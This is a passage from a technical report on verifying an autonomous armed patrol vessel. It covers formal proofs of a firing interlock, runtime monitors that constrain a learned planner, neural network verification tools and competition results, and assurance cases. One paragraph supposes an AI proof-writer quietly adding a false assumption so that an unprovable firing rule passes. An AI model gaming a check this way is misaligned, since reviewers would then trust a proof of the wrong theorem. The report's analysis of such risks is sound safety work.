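Writing the rules as formulas can expose conflicts between them. In a crossing, the patrol vessel must give way to a boat on its starboard side but hold its course and speed for a boat on its port side. If both boats approach at once, no action satisfies both duties. A model checker would find this conflict as soon as the engineers added a third vessel to the model, and they would then have to decide which duty comes first.

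Torben and colleagues' tests of a small vessel, described earlier, used formal versions of the regulations to score simulated runs. Such tests can find violations but cannot prove there are none. A closer precedent comes from aviation, where Webster and colleagues formalised parts of the UK's Rules of the Air and used a model checker to show that the software flying a pilotless aircraft obeys them, as Luckcuck (2021) describes in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*. Luckcuck cautions that such checks assume correct sensors. At sea, software verified to obey the crossing rule will still break it if the radar puts the other boat on the wrong side.

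### Probabilistic model checking

Engineers can also attach a probability to each move in a state diagram and have a program calculate the probability of an unwanted event. Suppose the planner wrongly calls for fire on a trawler while the gun is still taking aim. The invented table gives the probability of each event in any one second:

| Radio link | Operator overrides | Gun fires | Link changes | Nothing happens |
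|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 (fails) | 0.70 |
| Down | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 (returns) | 0.80 |

Let *u* be the probability that the gun fires before the operator overrides if the link is working now, and *d* the same probability if the link is down. Then

*u* = 0.05 + 0.05*d* + 0.70*u*

*d* = 0.05 + 0.15*u* + 0.80*d*.

The solution is *u* = 5/21, about 24 percent, and *d* = 3/7, about 43 percent. Unlike a simulation, the calculation has no sampling error, and tools such as PRISM do it for models with very many states.

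The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the table. If an enemy jams the link so that it fails with probability 0.30 each second and never returns, *u* rises to 64 percent. Engineers could measure the table's probabilities in peacetime exercises, but they would have to guess how well an enemy can jam the link. Reviewers should ask for the result over a range of assumptions, as with the traffic models used in simulation.

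### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), in which engineers flew aircraft running software that they had partly proved correct. The larger of its two aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, in 2013 hackers hired by DARPA gained enough control of the original version to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

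The engineers rebuilt the software on seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Researchers had proved that seL4's code meets its specification and that no program running on it can alter another's data without permission. The engineers could therefore keep some old, unproved software on board by isolating it. The hackers then received full administrator rights over one isolated section and had six weeks to break out of it. Fisher and colleagues report that the hackers could not break out or disrupt the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

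HACMS included a geofence that closely resembles the patrol vessel's interlock. This program overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a defined area, and the team proved that the geofence works as specified. In the final demonstration, neither a saboteur on the maintenance crew nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make the helicopter leave that area.

This is better evidence for naval use than the ACAS X work, because the proofs covered code that flew and that skilled opponents then attacked. Its scope was narrow. DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware worked correctly, and the seL4 proofs do not cover secrets that leak through the timing of a program's actions. The helicopter also did not have to identify anyone. An isolated program can still make a bad decision, and the kernel will deliver the resulting message to any program permitted to receive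 it.

Faults tend to turn up where the proofs stop. Fisher and colleagues describe a project that tested C compilers, the programs that translate C code into machine instructions, and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Those bugs lay in a part that the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware that it took for granted. After six processor-years of testing, the project had found no errors in the proved part. Reviewers of the patrol vessel should therefore concentrate their tests on the assumptions, such as the position fix and the firing delay. (How much a proof should lower an estimated failure rate is a separate question.)

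### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a complex one and blocks actions outside stated limits. The interlock does this for the planner. Its proof assumed nothing about the planner, since the model allowed for the planner calling for fire at any moment, so the developers can retrain the planner without invalidating the proof. This works only if the interlock controls the only path to the gun and the planner cannot tamper with it. A kernel like seL4 would help meet these conditions. Collins Aerospace (2025) has run autonomy software in an isolated section on seL4, though in a laboratory with a simulated aircraft.

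The stopping-distance theorem can also be used to build a monitor. With the figures above, the monitor would let the planner steer freely near an anchored ship until the distance fell to 120 metres, and would then brake the vessel. Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar final check for ACAS X, which would replace unsafe advice with safe advice. Such a monitor needs a safe action to fall back on. For the gun, the safe action is to hold fire, but for steering it is less obvious, because a vessel that stops suddenly in a busy channel may cause a collision.

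The proof behind a monitor applies only while the real world behaves like the model. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer addressed this in 2018 with justified speculative control, a method for programs that learn by trial and error. A monitor checks whether the model allows the machine's latest movement. If it does, the learner may choose only actions that the proof shows to be safe. If it does not, perhaps because a current is stronger than the model allows, the proof no longer justifies the restriction, and the learner may try other actions. This is reasonable for steering, since the actions proved safe may have become dangerous. The navy should not extend that freedom to the gun, which can stay locked until the model fits again.

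Vázquez and colleagues (2026) study a ship that leaves its operating envelope. Their software updates the model's probabilities from what the ship observes, then uses PRISM to recalculate the chance of failure from each type of situation. If the chance exceeds its limit, the software finds the worst situation and removes every exit from it in the model, so that no failure can follow. It repeats this until the limits hold, stopping after at most four situations.

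This lowers the calculated risk partly by definition, since a situation without exits cannot lead to a collision in the model. In the ship example, reaching such a situation represents a crash stop. A heavy vessel keeps moving for some time after its engines reverse, so the guarantee holds at sea only if the ship recognises the situation early enough to stop. The simplified case study did not test whether it would.

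### The cost of a proof

Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of code, took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. At that rate, proving a hypothetical 300-line interlock would take one person about four months. Small programs can take more work per line, though. Another team spent nearly two person-years on a web browser's safety checker with 100 lines of code and 10,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues advise writing the code and its proof together, because proving a finished program is harder. A navy that wants a proved interlock should therefore ask for one in the first contract.

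These figures date from before AI systems could write much of a proof, so they may overstate the work needed for a project that starts in 2026. A fair test of how much work AI saves would give similar code to teams with and without it and record all their hours, including time spent on specifications, failed attempts and repairs to the proof after each code change. Counting the theorems an AI system has proved would not measure that saving.

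Writing proofs is a relatively safe task to give to AI, because the checker rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it. But it will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. An AI system that could not prove the firing rule might add the assumption that consent is always current, which would make half the rule true automatically. Reviewers can skip the 10,000 lines of proof, but a person must read the theorem and every assumption behind it.

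*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of expert workshops, identifies the lack of clear requirements as a significant bottleneck in verifying new kinds of autonomous system. Making proofs easier to produce would not remove this bottleneck, because someone still has to decide how long consent to fire remains valid after the radio link fails. That decision belongs to the commander who will be accountable for the shot.

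## Mathematical verification of neural networks

The proof of the release interlock allowed for a learned planner that calls for fire at any moment. Engineers can also try to prove something about a trained network itself. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network is an ordinary calculation, so a statement of the following form is either true or false:

for every input in a set *X*, the output lies in a set *Y*.

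Engineers choose a set of inputs, *X*, and a set of acceptable outputs, *Y*. A verification tool then looks for a proof that every input in *X* produces an output in *Y*, or for a counterexample. If it finds neither in the time allowed, it gives no answer.

### Local robustness

For the contact classifier, the usual statement concerns small changes to one picture. Let *x* be a stored picture of a trawler, *x*′ an altered version and *δ* the largest change allowed to any pixel. The classifier is locally robust at *x* if it gives *x*′ the same label as *x* whenever

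|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *δ* for every pixel *i*.

If *δ* is two shades, each pixel can take five values, so for a picture of 10,000 pixels, *X* contains 5 to the power of 10,000 pictures, a number with 6,990 digits. A proof would rule out every adversarial example within *δ* of the original picture, including those no attacker has thought of.

The definition of robustness compares the classifier's labels with each other, not with the correct label, so a classifier that labelled every contact hostile would be perfectly robust. Engineers therefore usually count a picture as a success only if the classifier is robust on it and labels it correctly.

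Each proof also covers only one picture and its near copies. In the next frame of the same video, the trawler has risen on a wave, and some pixels along its edge have changed from dark hull to bright sky. Their brightness may have changed by 100 shades, so the proof doesn't cover the new frame.

### Interval bounds

Many networks consist of rectified units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products to get a total *z*, and outputs max(0, *z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise.

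Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the calculation with a range:

1. Each pixel gets the range from *x*ᵢ − *δ* to *x*ᵢ + *δ*.
2. To find a unit's highest total, the tool takes the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lowest total.
3. It replaces any negative end of the resulting range with zero, as the unit would.
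4. It repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for each label's score.

If the lowest possible civilian score is above the highest possible hostile score, the classifier is robust for that picture. The calculation takes little more time than running the network twice. The score ranges it produces are never too narrow, apart from rounding errors, but they are often much too wide.

A tiny network shows why. Two identical units receive the same number *x*, between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference:

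*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, *x*), *y* = *a* − *b*.

Suppose the engineers need to prove that *y* = *a* − *b* stays below 0.5. Both *a* and *b* range from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic puts *y* between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, which is too wide a range to prove it. But *a* and *b* are always equal, so *y* is always 0. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats *a* and *b* as unrelated and so allows for *a* being 1 while *b* is 0. In a deep network, this kind of error can grow from layer to layer.

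Developers can reduce the problem during training. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) included the bounds in the training objective, so that training favoured weights that kept the ranges narrow. Interval bounds, which can be loose on other networks, were tight on networks trained this way.

### Exact solvers

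An exact solver looks for a counterexample, here a value of *x* between 0 and 1 that makes *y* at least 0.5. Each rectified unit is either active (it outputs its total) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once the solver has fixed these states, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard software solves those quickly. The small network has four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | What follows | Output *y* |
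|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | *a* = *x* and *b* = *x* | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0, so *x* = 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | *x* ≤ 0 and *x* ≥ 0, so *x* = 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 0.5, so the property holds.

Satisfiability solvers treat "this unit is active" as a yes-or-no variable and backtrack when a choice leads to a contradiction. Mixed-integer solvers use a variable *s* that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's total *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, four inequalities force its output *h* to equal max(0, *z*):

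*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *us*, *h* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *s*).

When *s* is 1, the second and fourth give *h* = *z*. When *s* is 0, the first and third give *h* = 0.

The difficulty is the number of cases, which doubles with every unit. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Branch and bound

In branch and bound, the tool first calculates quick bounds for the whole of *X*. If they prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it divides the problem in two and tries again on each part, until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

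In the small network, it could split the range of *x*. On each half, interval arithmetic puts *y* between −0.5 and 0.5, which narrowly fails because *y* must be below 0.5. On each quarter, *y* lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and the four proofs together cover the whole range.

Splitting the input ranges works when a network takes a few measured quantities but not when it takes a picture, because halving the range of each of 10,000 pixels would create 2^10,000 parts. For pictures, tools usually split on whether a unit in the network is active or inactive.

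Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, and linear bound propagation tightens them by describing each unit with formulas in the original inputs instead of plain numbers. In the small network, *x* is never negative, so the tool records *a* = *x* and *b* = *x*, and gets *y* = *x* − *x* = 0 without splitting. If a unit could be in either state, the tool encloses it between two straight lines. For example, if the total *z* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) lies between 0 and (*z* + 1)/2.

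### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The founding result concerns ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its table of advice needed more than two gigabytes of memory, so engineers explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 rectified linear units in six layers. It takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

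Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems. Its solver temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its total input, then corrects it. The solver splits the problem into cases for that unit only after repeated corrections. Often, splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough to determine the state of all the others.

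The team tested ten properties. The table gives five of them, with the total computing time for the answers obtained.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If it is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
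| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was "weak left", the new advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input for which the network's output differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. The team had already seen signs of this mismatch in simulations and expected retraining to correct it.

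Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The engineers later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The engineers may well have been right, but a navy should require a written reason if its programme drops a property after it fails.

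The team also tested local robustness around five inputs to one network. For one of them, the solver found a counterexample at a *δ* of 0.05 and proved that none existed at 0.025. For another, it proved robustness at 0.1 in four hours.

Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so every known method takes extremely long in the worst case. Their proofs also cover only single pieces of advice. To prove that two aircraft following a series of them will not collide, engineers would need a model of how the aircraft move, like the one used for ACAS X.

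### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers now compare their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses 150. The 2025 edition had 16 main sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 24, and 11 teams entered 13 tools.

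Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The table shows how its results varied.

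| Networks | Weights | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifiers of small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

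Verification tools have improved since 2017, when the ACAS Xu problems took the solver hours or could not be solved. Three tools later solved all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

Entrants propose many of the problems themselves and often remove those that are too easy, so the 94 percent figure does not estimate the chance that a tool could verify a navy's classifier. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many weights but were much harder to verify, partly because they contain more complicated operations than rectified units.

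Developers can make a network easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained for provable robustness on photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to two shades in 255, the more provably robust of two networks labelled 84 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly and was provably robust on 66 percent. With changes of up to eight shades, the corresponding figures for the more provably robust network were 57 and 35 percent. A classifier that mislabelled 43 percent of boats would be of little use on a patrol vessel, even if engineers could prove that small changes to the pictures did not affect its labels.

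### Errors in the verification tools

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, while nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

False counterexamples waste time but are easy to detect, because anyone can run the network on the input and check the output. A false proof is more dangerous because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so the error goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

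In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the competition's vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the people who proposed the problems had removed the pictures for which they could find an adversarial example, so a program that always answered "proved" without examining the network might have got the same score. To catch false claims of proof, the competition includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples and others whose answers the proposers know from the way they built them.

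The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A competition result without errors does not certify a tool for use on a weapon. Unlike theorem provers, most of these tools produce no proof that a separate program could check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Until then, a weapons programme could run two unrelated tools and investigate every disagreement.

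Rounding can also make a network behave differently on the vessel than in the proof. Many verification tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but the vessel's computer rounds, and different computers may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result. If the civilian score exceeds the hostile score by only a millionth in the proof, the vessel's computer could still label the same object hostile. Engineers should therefore prove that the scores differ by more than the largest rounding error.

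### Specifying "every civilian boat"

The ACAS Xu properties are meaningful because the inputs are measured quantities with ranges that are easy to specify, such as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. If the patrol vessel's planner also received a few measured quantities and a label for each contact, engineers could state the valuable property that the planner never calls for fire on a contact labelled "civilian". Today's tools might be able to prove this property for a small planner.

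The proof would protect a trawler only if the label was right. To prove that the classifier labels every civilian boat correctly, *X* would have to contain every picture that a camera might take of one, and *Y* would be the label "civilian". Nobody can define that *X*. Kroll and Berzins describe the same missing specification for learned components in general, and faster solvers do not supply it. Local robustness uses a set that engineers can define, which is why researchers study it so much, but new pictures of boats at sea rarely differ from stored ones by only two shades per pixel.

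### Fog, camera angle and generated pictures

Researchers have tried to define more realistic sets by describing changes in the scene instead of changes in the pixels. Fog is a simple example. If a pixel has brightness *p* and the fog has brightness *g*, a rough formula for the foggy pixel is

(1 − *t*)*p* + *tg*,

where *t* runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing visible). A hull pixel of brightness 40 in fog of brightness 200 becomes 88 when *t* is 0.3. That is a change of 48 shades, far beyond the usual *δ*, but all the pixels now depend on one unknown. Engineers can add the formula to the front of the network as an extra layer, with *t* as the only input, and let branch and bound divide the range of *t*. The proof then covers one boat in one pose, in fog that obeys the formula. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so someone would have to compare the formula with photographs.

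Changes in camera position and angle are harder to verify. In one set of competition problems, tools must determine whether a network still recognises an object when an indoor camera moves or turns slightly. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. A patrol vessel that rolls by five degrees turns its camera by 20,000 times that angle.

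A third approach uses a generator, a second network that draws pictures from a few numbers. One set of competition problems joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The generator takes the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Verification tools check whether the estimate stays close to the intended distance, and the best tool settled 20 of 21 problems. A proof covers every picture the generator can draw from the stated inputs. If the generator cannot draw a refugee raft, the proof does not cover rafts, so engineers have to validate the generator as they would a simulator.

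### Perception contracts

Engineers can also state how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate, which avoids the need to specify the pictures. This limit on the difference between a sensing component's output and the true state of the world is called a perception contract.

In the earlier stopping-distance example, the vessel must begin to react at least 120 metres from an anchored ship. Suppose a neural network estimates this distance from camera images, and the contract requires that the estimate never exceed the true distance by more than 15 percent. If the vessel begins to react when the estimate falls to 138 metres, the true distance is at least 138/1.15 = 120 metres, and the vessel stops in time. This proof holds for any network that satisfies the contract.

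Someone still has to prove that the network meets the requirement. In the most similar competition problems, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera pictures. The tools had to check whether its output stayed within a stated margin of a simple linear formula, given the aircraft's position and heading. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, and all nine found that one of the properties was false. A generator produced these pictures too, so the result holds at the airport only if the real runway looks like the generated one.

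Contracts work well for distances and angles because a laser rangefinder or a survey can measure the true value. They help much less with the classifier, because no instrument measures whether a boat is civilian, and a contract that allowed no wrong "hostile" labels would restate the original problem.

### Probabilistic guarantees

Ladner and colleagues note that conformal methods scale better to larger networks but give only probabilistic guarantees. Conformal prediction needs only a sample of the network's results. Suppose engineers randomly select pictures of 999 civilian boats from the strait's traffic and record the highest hostile score the network gives them. If the next civilian boat is randomly selected from the same traffic in the same way, the probability that its score exceeds all 999 is at most one in 1,000. This holds for a network of any size or design. Two of the tools in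 the 2026 competition include conformal methods.

On the patrol vessel, an error rate of one in 1,000 would still allow about ten wrong labels among 9,990 civilian contacts. Because this rate is an average measured on random traffic, it is not guaranteed to hold for rafts alone, in another strait or for a boat that an enemy has painted.

Randomised smoothing does give protection against an opponent, although a limited one. The software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, no change smaller than

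*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With *σ* at 10 shades and *p* at 99 percent, *R* is about 23. An opponent who spreads a change of that size evenly over 10,000 pixels can alter each by only 0.23 of a shade.

Engineers can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. A vote over 1,000 noisy copies would also occupy the vessel's computer for nearly seven minutes, at the 0.4 seconds per picture assumed earlier.

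### The distance to networks in use

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and classify 32-by-32-pixel images with about 60 percent accuracy. The smallest standard vision transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2020 has 86 million weights, more than 1,000 times as many as those in the competition. The competition's object detector takes 52-by-52-pixel images, while detectors in practical use often take 640-by-640-pixel images, which have about 150 times as many pixels. The competition detector's proposers had also replaced its main part with a much smaller network. Even then, the property to be verified required only that at least one of the detector's boxes still identify the object, so proving it would not rule out a false "hostile" box elsewhere in the image.

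Planning networks are further from being verified. The competition's control problems include nine tasks with two to six measured inputs and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights, and the best tools settled all of them. A planner that tracked the position, course and speed of 15 boats would have 60 inputs, and its decisions would depend on how those boats reacted over many minutes. A planner built on a large language model would have billions of weights, while the largest network in the competition's main table has 138 million.

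Designers can plan for a proof by separating the tasks. A small network with a few measured inputs could decide when to call for fire, and engineers could verify it much as they verified the ACAS Xu networks. The large classifier that supplies labels to this network would still need testing on real boats.

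## Combining the evidence

The patrol vessel's reviewers now have a proof about the interlock, a simulated collision rate, the classifier's error rates and a record of 60 clean missions. These results are hard to compare because the proof is a yes or a no, the collision rate is per mission, the error rates are per contact, and each result rests on its own assumptions. To show which result supports which conclusion, reviewers need an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

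### An assurance case for the patrol vessel

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A safety case contains claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A claim without a justification becomes an assumption. "The vessel is safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so engineers divide it into sub-claims until they reach ones that evidence can settle.

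The top claim for the patrol vessel might be that it is acceptably unlikely to cause an unwanted event on routine patrol in the strait this summer, in daylight and in waves of up to three metres. The table gives a short case with one sub-claim for each unwanted event. All the figures are invented.

| The vessel is unlikely to… | Evidence | Assumptions | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire outside the declared area | Proof of the firing rule; 300,000 clean bench tests | The position fix and the stored boundary are right; the barrel stays steady after the last check | A wave could tip the barrel in the tenth of a second before the shot |
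| collide | Stopping-distance theorem; simulated rate of one collision in a million missions; 60 clean missions | The radar detects boats in time; the traffic model matches the strait | In three-metre waves, the simulated radar detects a fishing boat at three times the measured range |
| fire on a civilian boat inside the area | False-alarm rate of 1 percent on stored recordings; the operator can override | Boats in the recordings resemble those in the strait; the operator judges independently | About 81 civilian boats would get three hostile labels in a row over the vessel's life |

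The three sub-claims support the top claim only if no other serious unwanted event is likely. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a side claim. Engineers often leave side claims out of a sketch, but in a real case they have to state and justify them. The evidence for this one is the hazard analysis, which nobody can prove complete. For instance, the table omits the danger to the crew of a support boat towing the vessel if the vessel's engine suddenly starts.

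Counter-evidence can be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that a claim is false, or an undercutting defeater, which only removes a reason to believe it. The radar comparison undercuts the second sub-claim. The vessel may still avoid collisions in heavy seas, but reviewers can no longer treat the simulated rate as evidence that it does. Engineers could correct the simulator or limit the claim to calm water.

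The 81 civilian boats nearly rebut the third sub-claim, because only the operator can prevent a wrong label from leading to a shot. More tests of the same classifier would not help. The team has to change the vessel, change how the navy uses it, or give up the claim.

### Contracts between components

A proof about one component often depends on something that another component must supply. In contract-based design, engineers write down what each component guarantees and what it assumes, then check that some other component or person guarantees each assumption. A perception contract is one example. Glomsrud applied the method to the whole collision-avoidance system of an autonomous ferry that follows a fixed route and avoids other craft by changing its speed.

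The contract for the ferry's motion planner guarantees that each position and speed the planner orders will keep the ferry safe. It assumes that somebody has entered a valid route and a safe minimum distance, that the sensing system supplies accurate data about obstacles and the ferry, and that the positioning system moves the ferry as ordered. The other contracts guarantee that these assumptions hold. The sensing system's contract also assumes that obstacles behave in ways typical of the location. No component can guarantee that, so engineers have to validate it on the water.

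Testers then use each component's contract to design its simulation tests. The contract's assumptions determine which conditions to test and how accurately neighbouring components must be simulated, and its guarantee determines what counts as a pass.

Suppose the patrol vessel's collision-avoidance program guarantees to keep the vessel at least 100 metres from other craft, provided that the radar reports each boat at least 4 kilometres away. The radar's makers guarantee detection at 5 kilometres in calm water but only 1.5 in three-metre waves (all figures are invented). Comparing the two contracts is enough to show that the radar is not guaranteed to meet the program's condition in such waves. The contracts also show that testers should simulate boats that first appear at exactly 4 kilometres, because that is the hardest case the program must handle.

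Glomsrud reports the contracts but no simulation results, and leaves the method for turning contracts into test plans to further research. The study is therefore evidence that contracts can organise a case, but not that they expose faults other methods miss. Several of the ferry's contracts also require data "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy" without giving the figure testers would need to decide whether a component had passed.

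### When proof, simulation and experiment disagree

Engineers can also use different methods to answer the same question and investigate any disagreement. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) did this for a robot that hands an object to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors report that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. The team required a success rate of 95 percent for use in a factory and 60 percent for research.

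| Step | Method | Success rate | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilistic model checking | Almost 100% | Only a timeout could cause a failure in the model |
| 2 | 100 simulated handovers | 80% | The robot sometimes dropped the object, which the model had left out |
| 3 | 100 real handovers with ten volunteers | 88% | The robot dropped the object twice, and its sensors missed a hand or a gentle pull ten times |
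| 4 | 500 simulated handovers, after corrections | 87.8% | The control program crashed once |
| 5 | Probabilistic model checking, after corrections | 88.0% | The first model had given the sensors too many chances |

When the team put the measured sensor error rates into the formal model, the model still gave a success rate of almost 100 percent. This was because it let each sensor repeat its reading until one was correct, whereas the measured rates were for a whole handover. Allowing only one reading per handover reduced the success rate to 90.0 percent, and adding dropped objects and the program crash reduced it to 88.0 percent.

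The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The final model-checking result is just the product of four success rates:

0.998 × 0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 ≈ 0.880.

The first comes from the simulated crash and the other three from the experiment that the result is supposed to confirm. The team also adjusted the simulator to match the experiment, partly by trial and error. With 88 successes in 100, the true rate could be anywhere between about 80 and 94 percent, so agreement within 0.2 points does not show that any of the three figures is that accurate. The team could have run a stricter check by adjusting the models to five of the volunteers and then predicting the results for the other five.

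The team learned more from the disagreements between the simulation and the experiment. Simulation showed that the robot could drop objects and revealed a crash that never occurred in the real handovers. The experiment showed that the first simulator greatly overestimated how often the robot dropped objects.

One disagreement came from the wording of the requirement that the robot must hand over the object if the person is ready. The robot passed all 446 times in simulation, but with real people it failed 10 times out of 98. The simulator's automatic checker counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could never count as a failure. If the checker for the patrol vessel similarly treated a boat as hostile whenever the classifier labelled it so, the simulator would never record a shot at a civilian boat, even when the vessel had fired on one.

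When methods still give different results after a team has made all the corrections it can, Webster and colleagues suggest relying on the lowest result. If three methods put a system's reliability at 92, 93 and 98 percent, all three support a claim of at least 92 percent. This is reasonable if the methods have different weaknesses, but all three estimates could be too high for the same reason.

### Assumptions that several methods share

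On the patrol vessel, the proof, the bench tests and the simulation might all depend on the assumption that the satellite position is correct. Good results from all three would then be no evidence about what happens when the position is wrong. Webster and colleagues give a similar warning about testing and model checking the same model, since its mistakes affect both. Reviewers can look for this problem by listing the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and marking any that recur. They could then ask for a test that compares the satellite position with radar bearings to surveyed landmarks.

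Components can share a mistaken assumption too. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier controlled the pumps. Both had faults, and the chosen computer's commands never reached the pumps. A separate monitor detected the low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The controls and the alarm depended on the same wrong test of whether a fuel computer was healthy.

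Assessors cannot safely multiply the failure probabilities of two programs, because some inputs are hard for both. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, they will usually fail together on more than one in a million.

### An interlock that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found that multiplying probabilities is easier to justify when one of the two components is simple enough to have no design faults. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up.

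A component is perfect, in this sense, if it will never fail because of a design fault, however long it runs. Assessors cannot be certain that a component is perfect, so they state a probability that it is imperfect. When a simple component backs up a complex one, whether the simple one is imperfect does not depend on whether the complex one fails on a given demand. So if the complex component fails on a given demand with probability *p*, and the simple one is imperfect with probability *q*, both fail on that demand with probability at most *pq*. This bound rests on the cautious assumption that the simple component, if imperfect, fails every time it is needed.

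Suppose the patrol vessel's planner asks for a shot outside the declared area on one contact in 100, and there is a 1 percent chance that the interlock is imperfect (both figures are invented). The probability of such a shot is at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per contact. Over 10,000 contacts, it is tempting to continue:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

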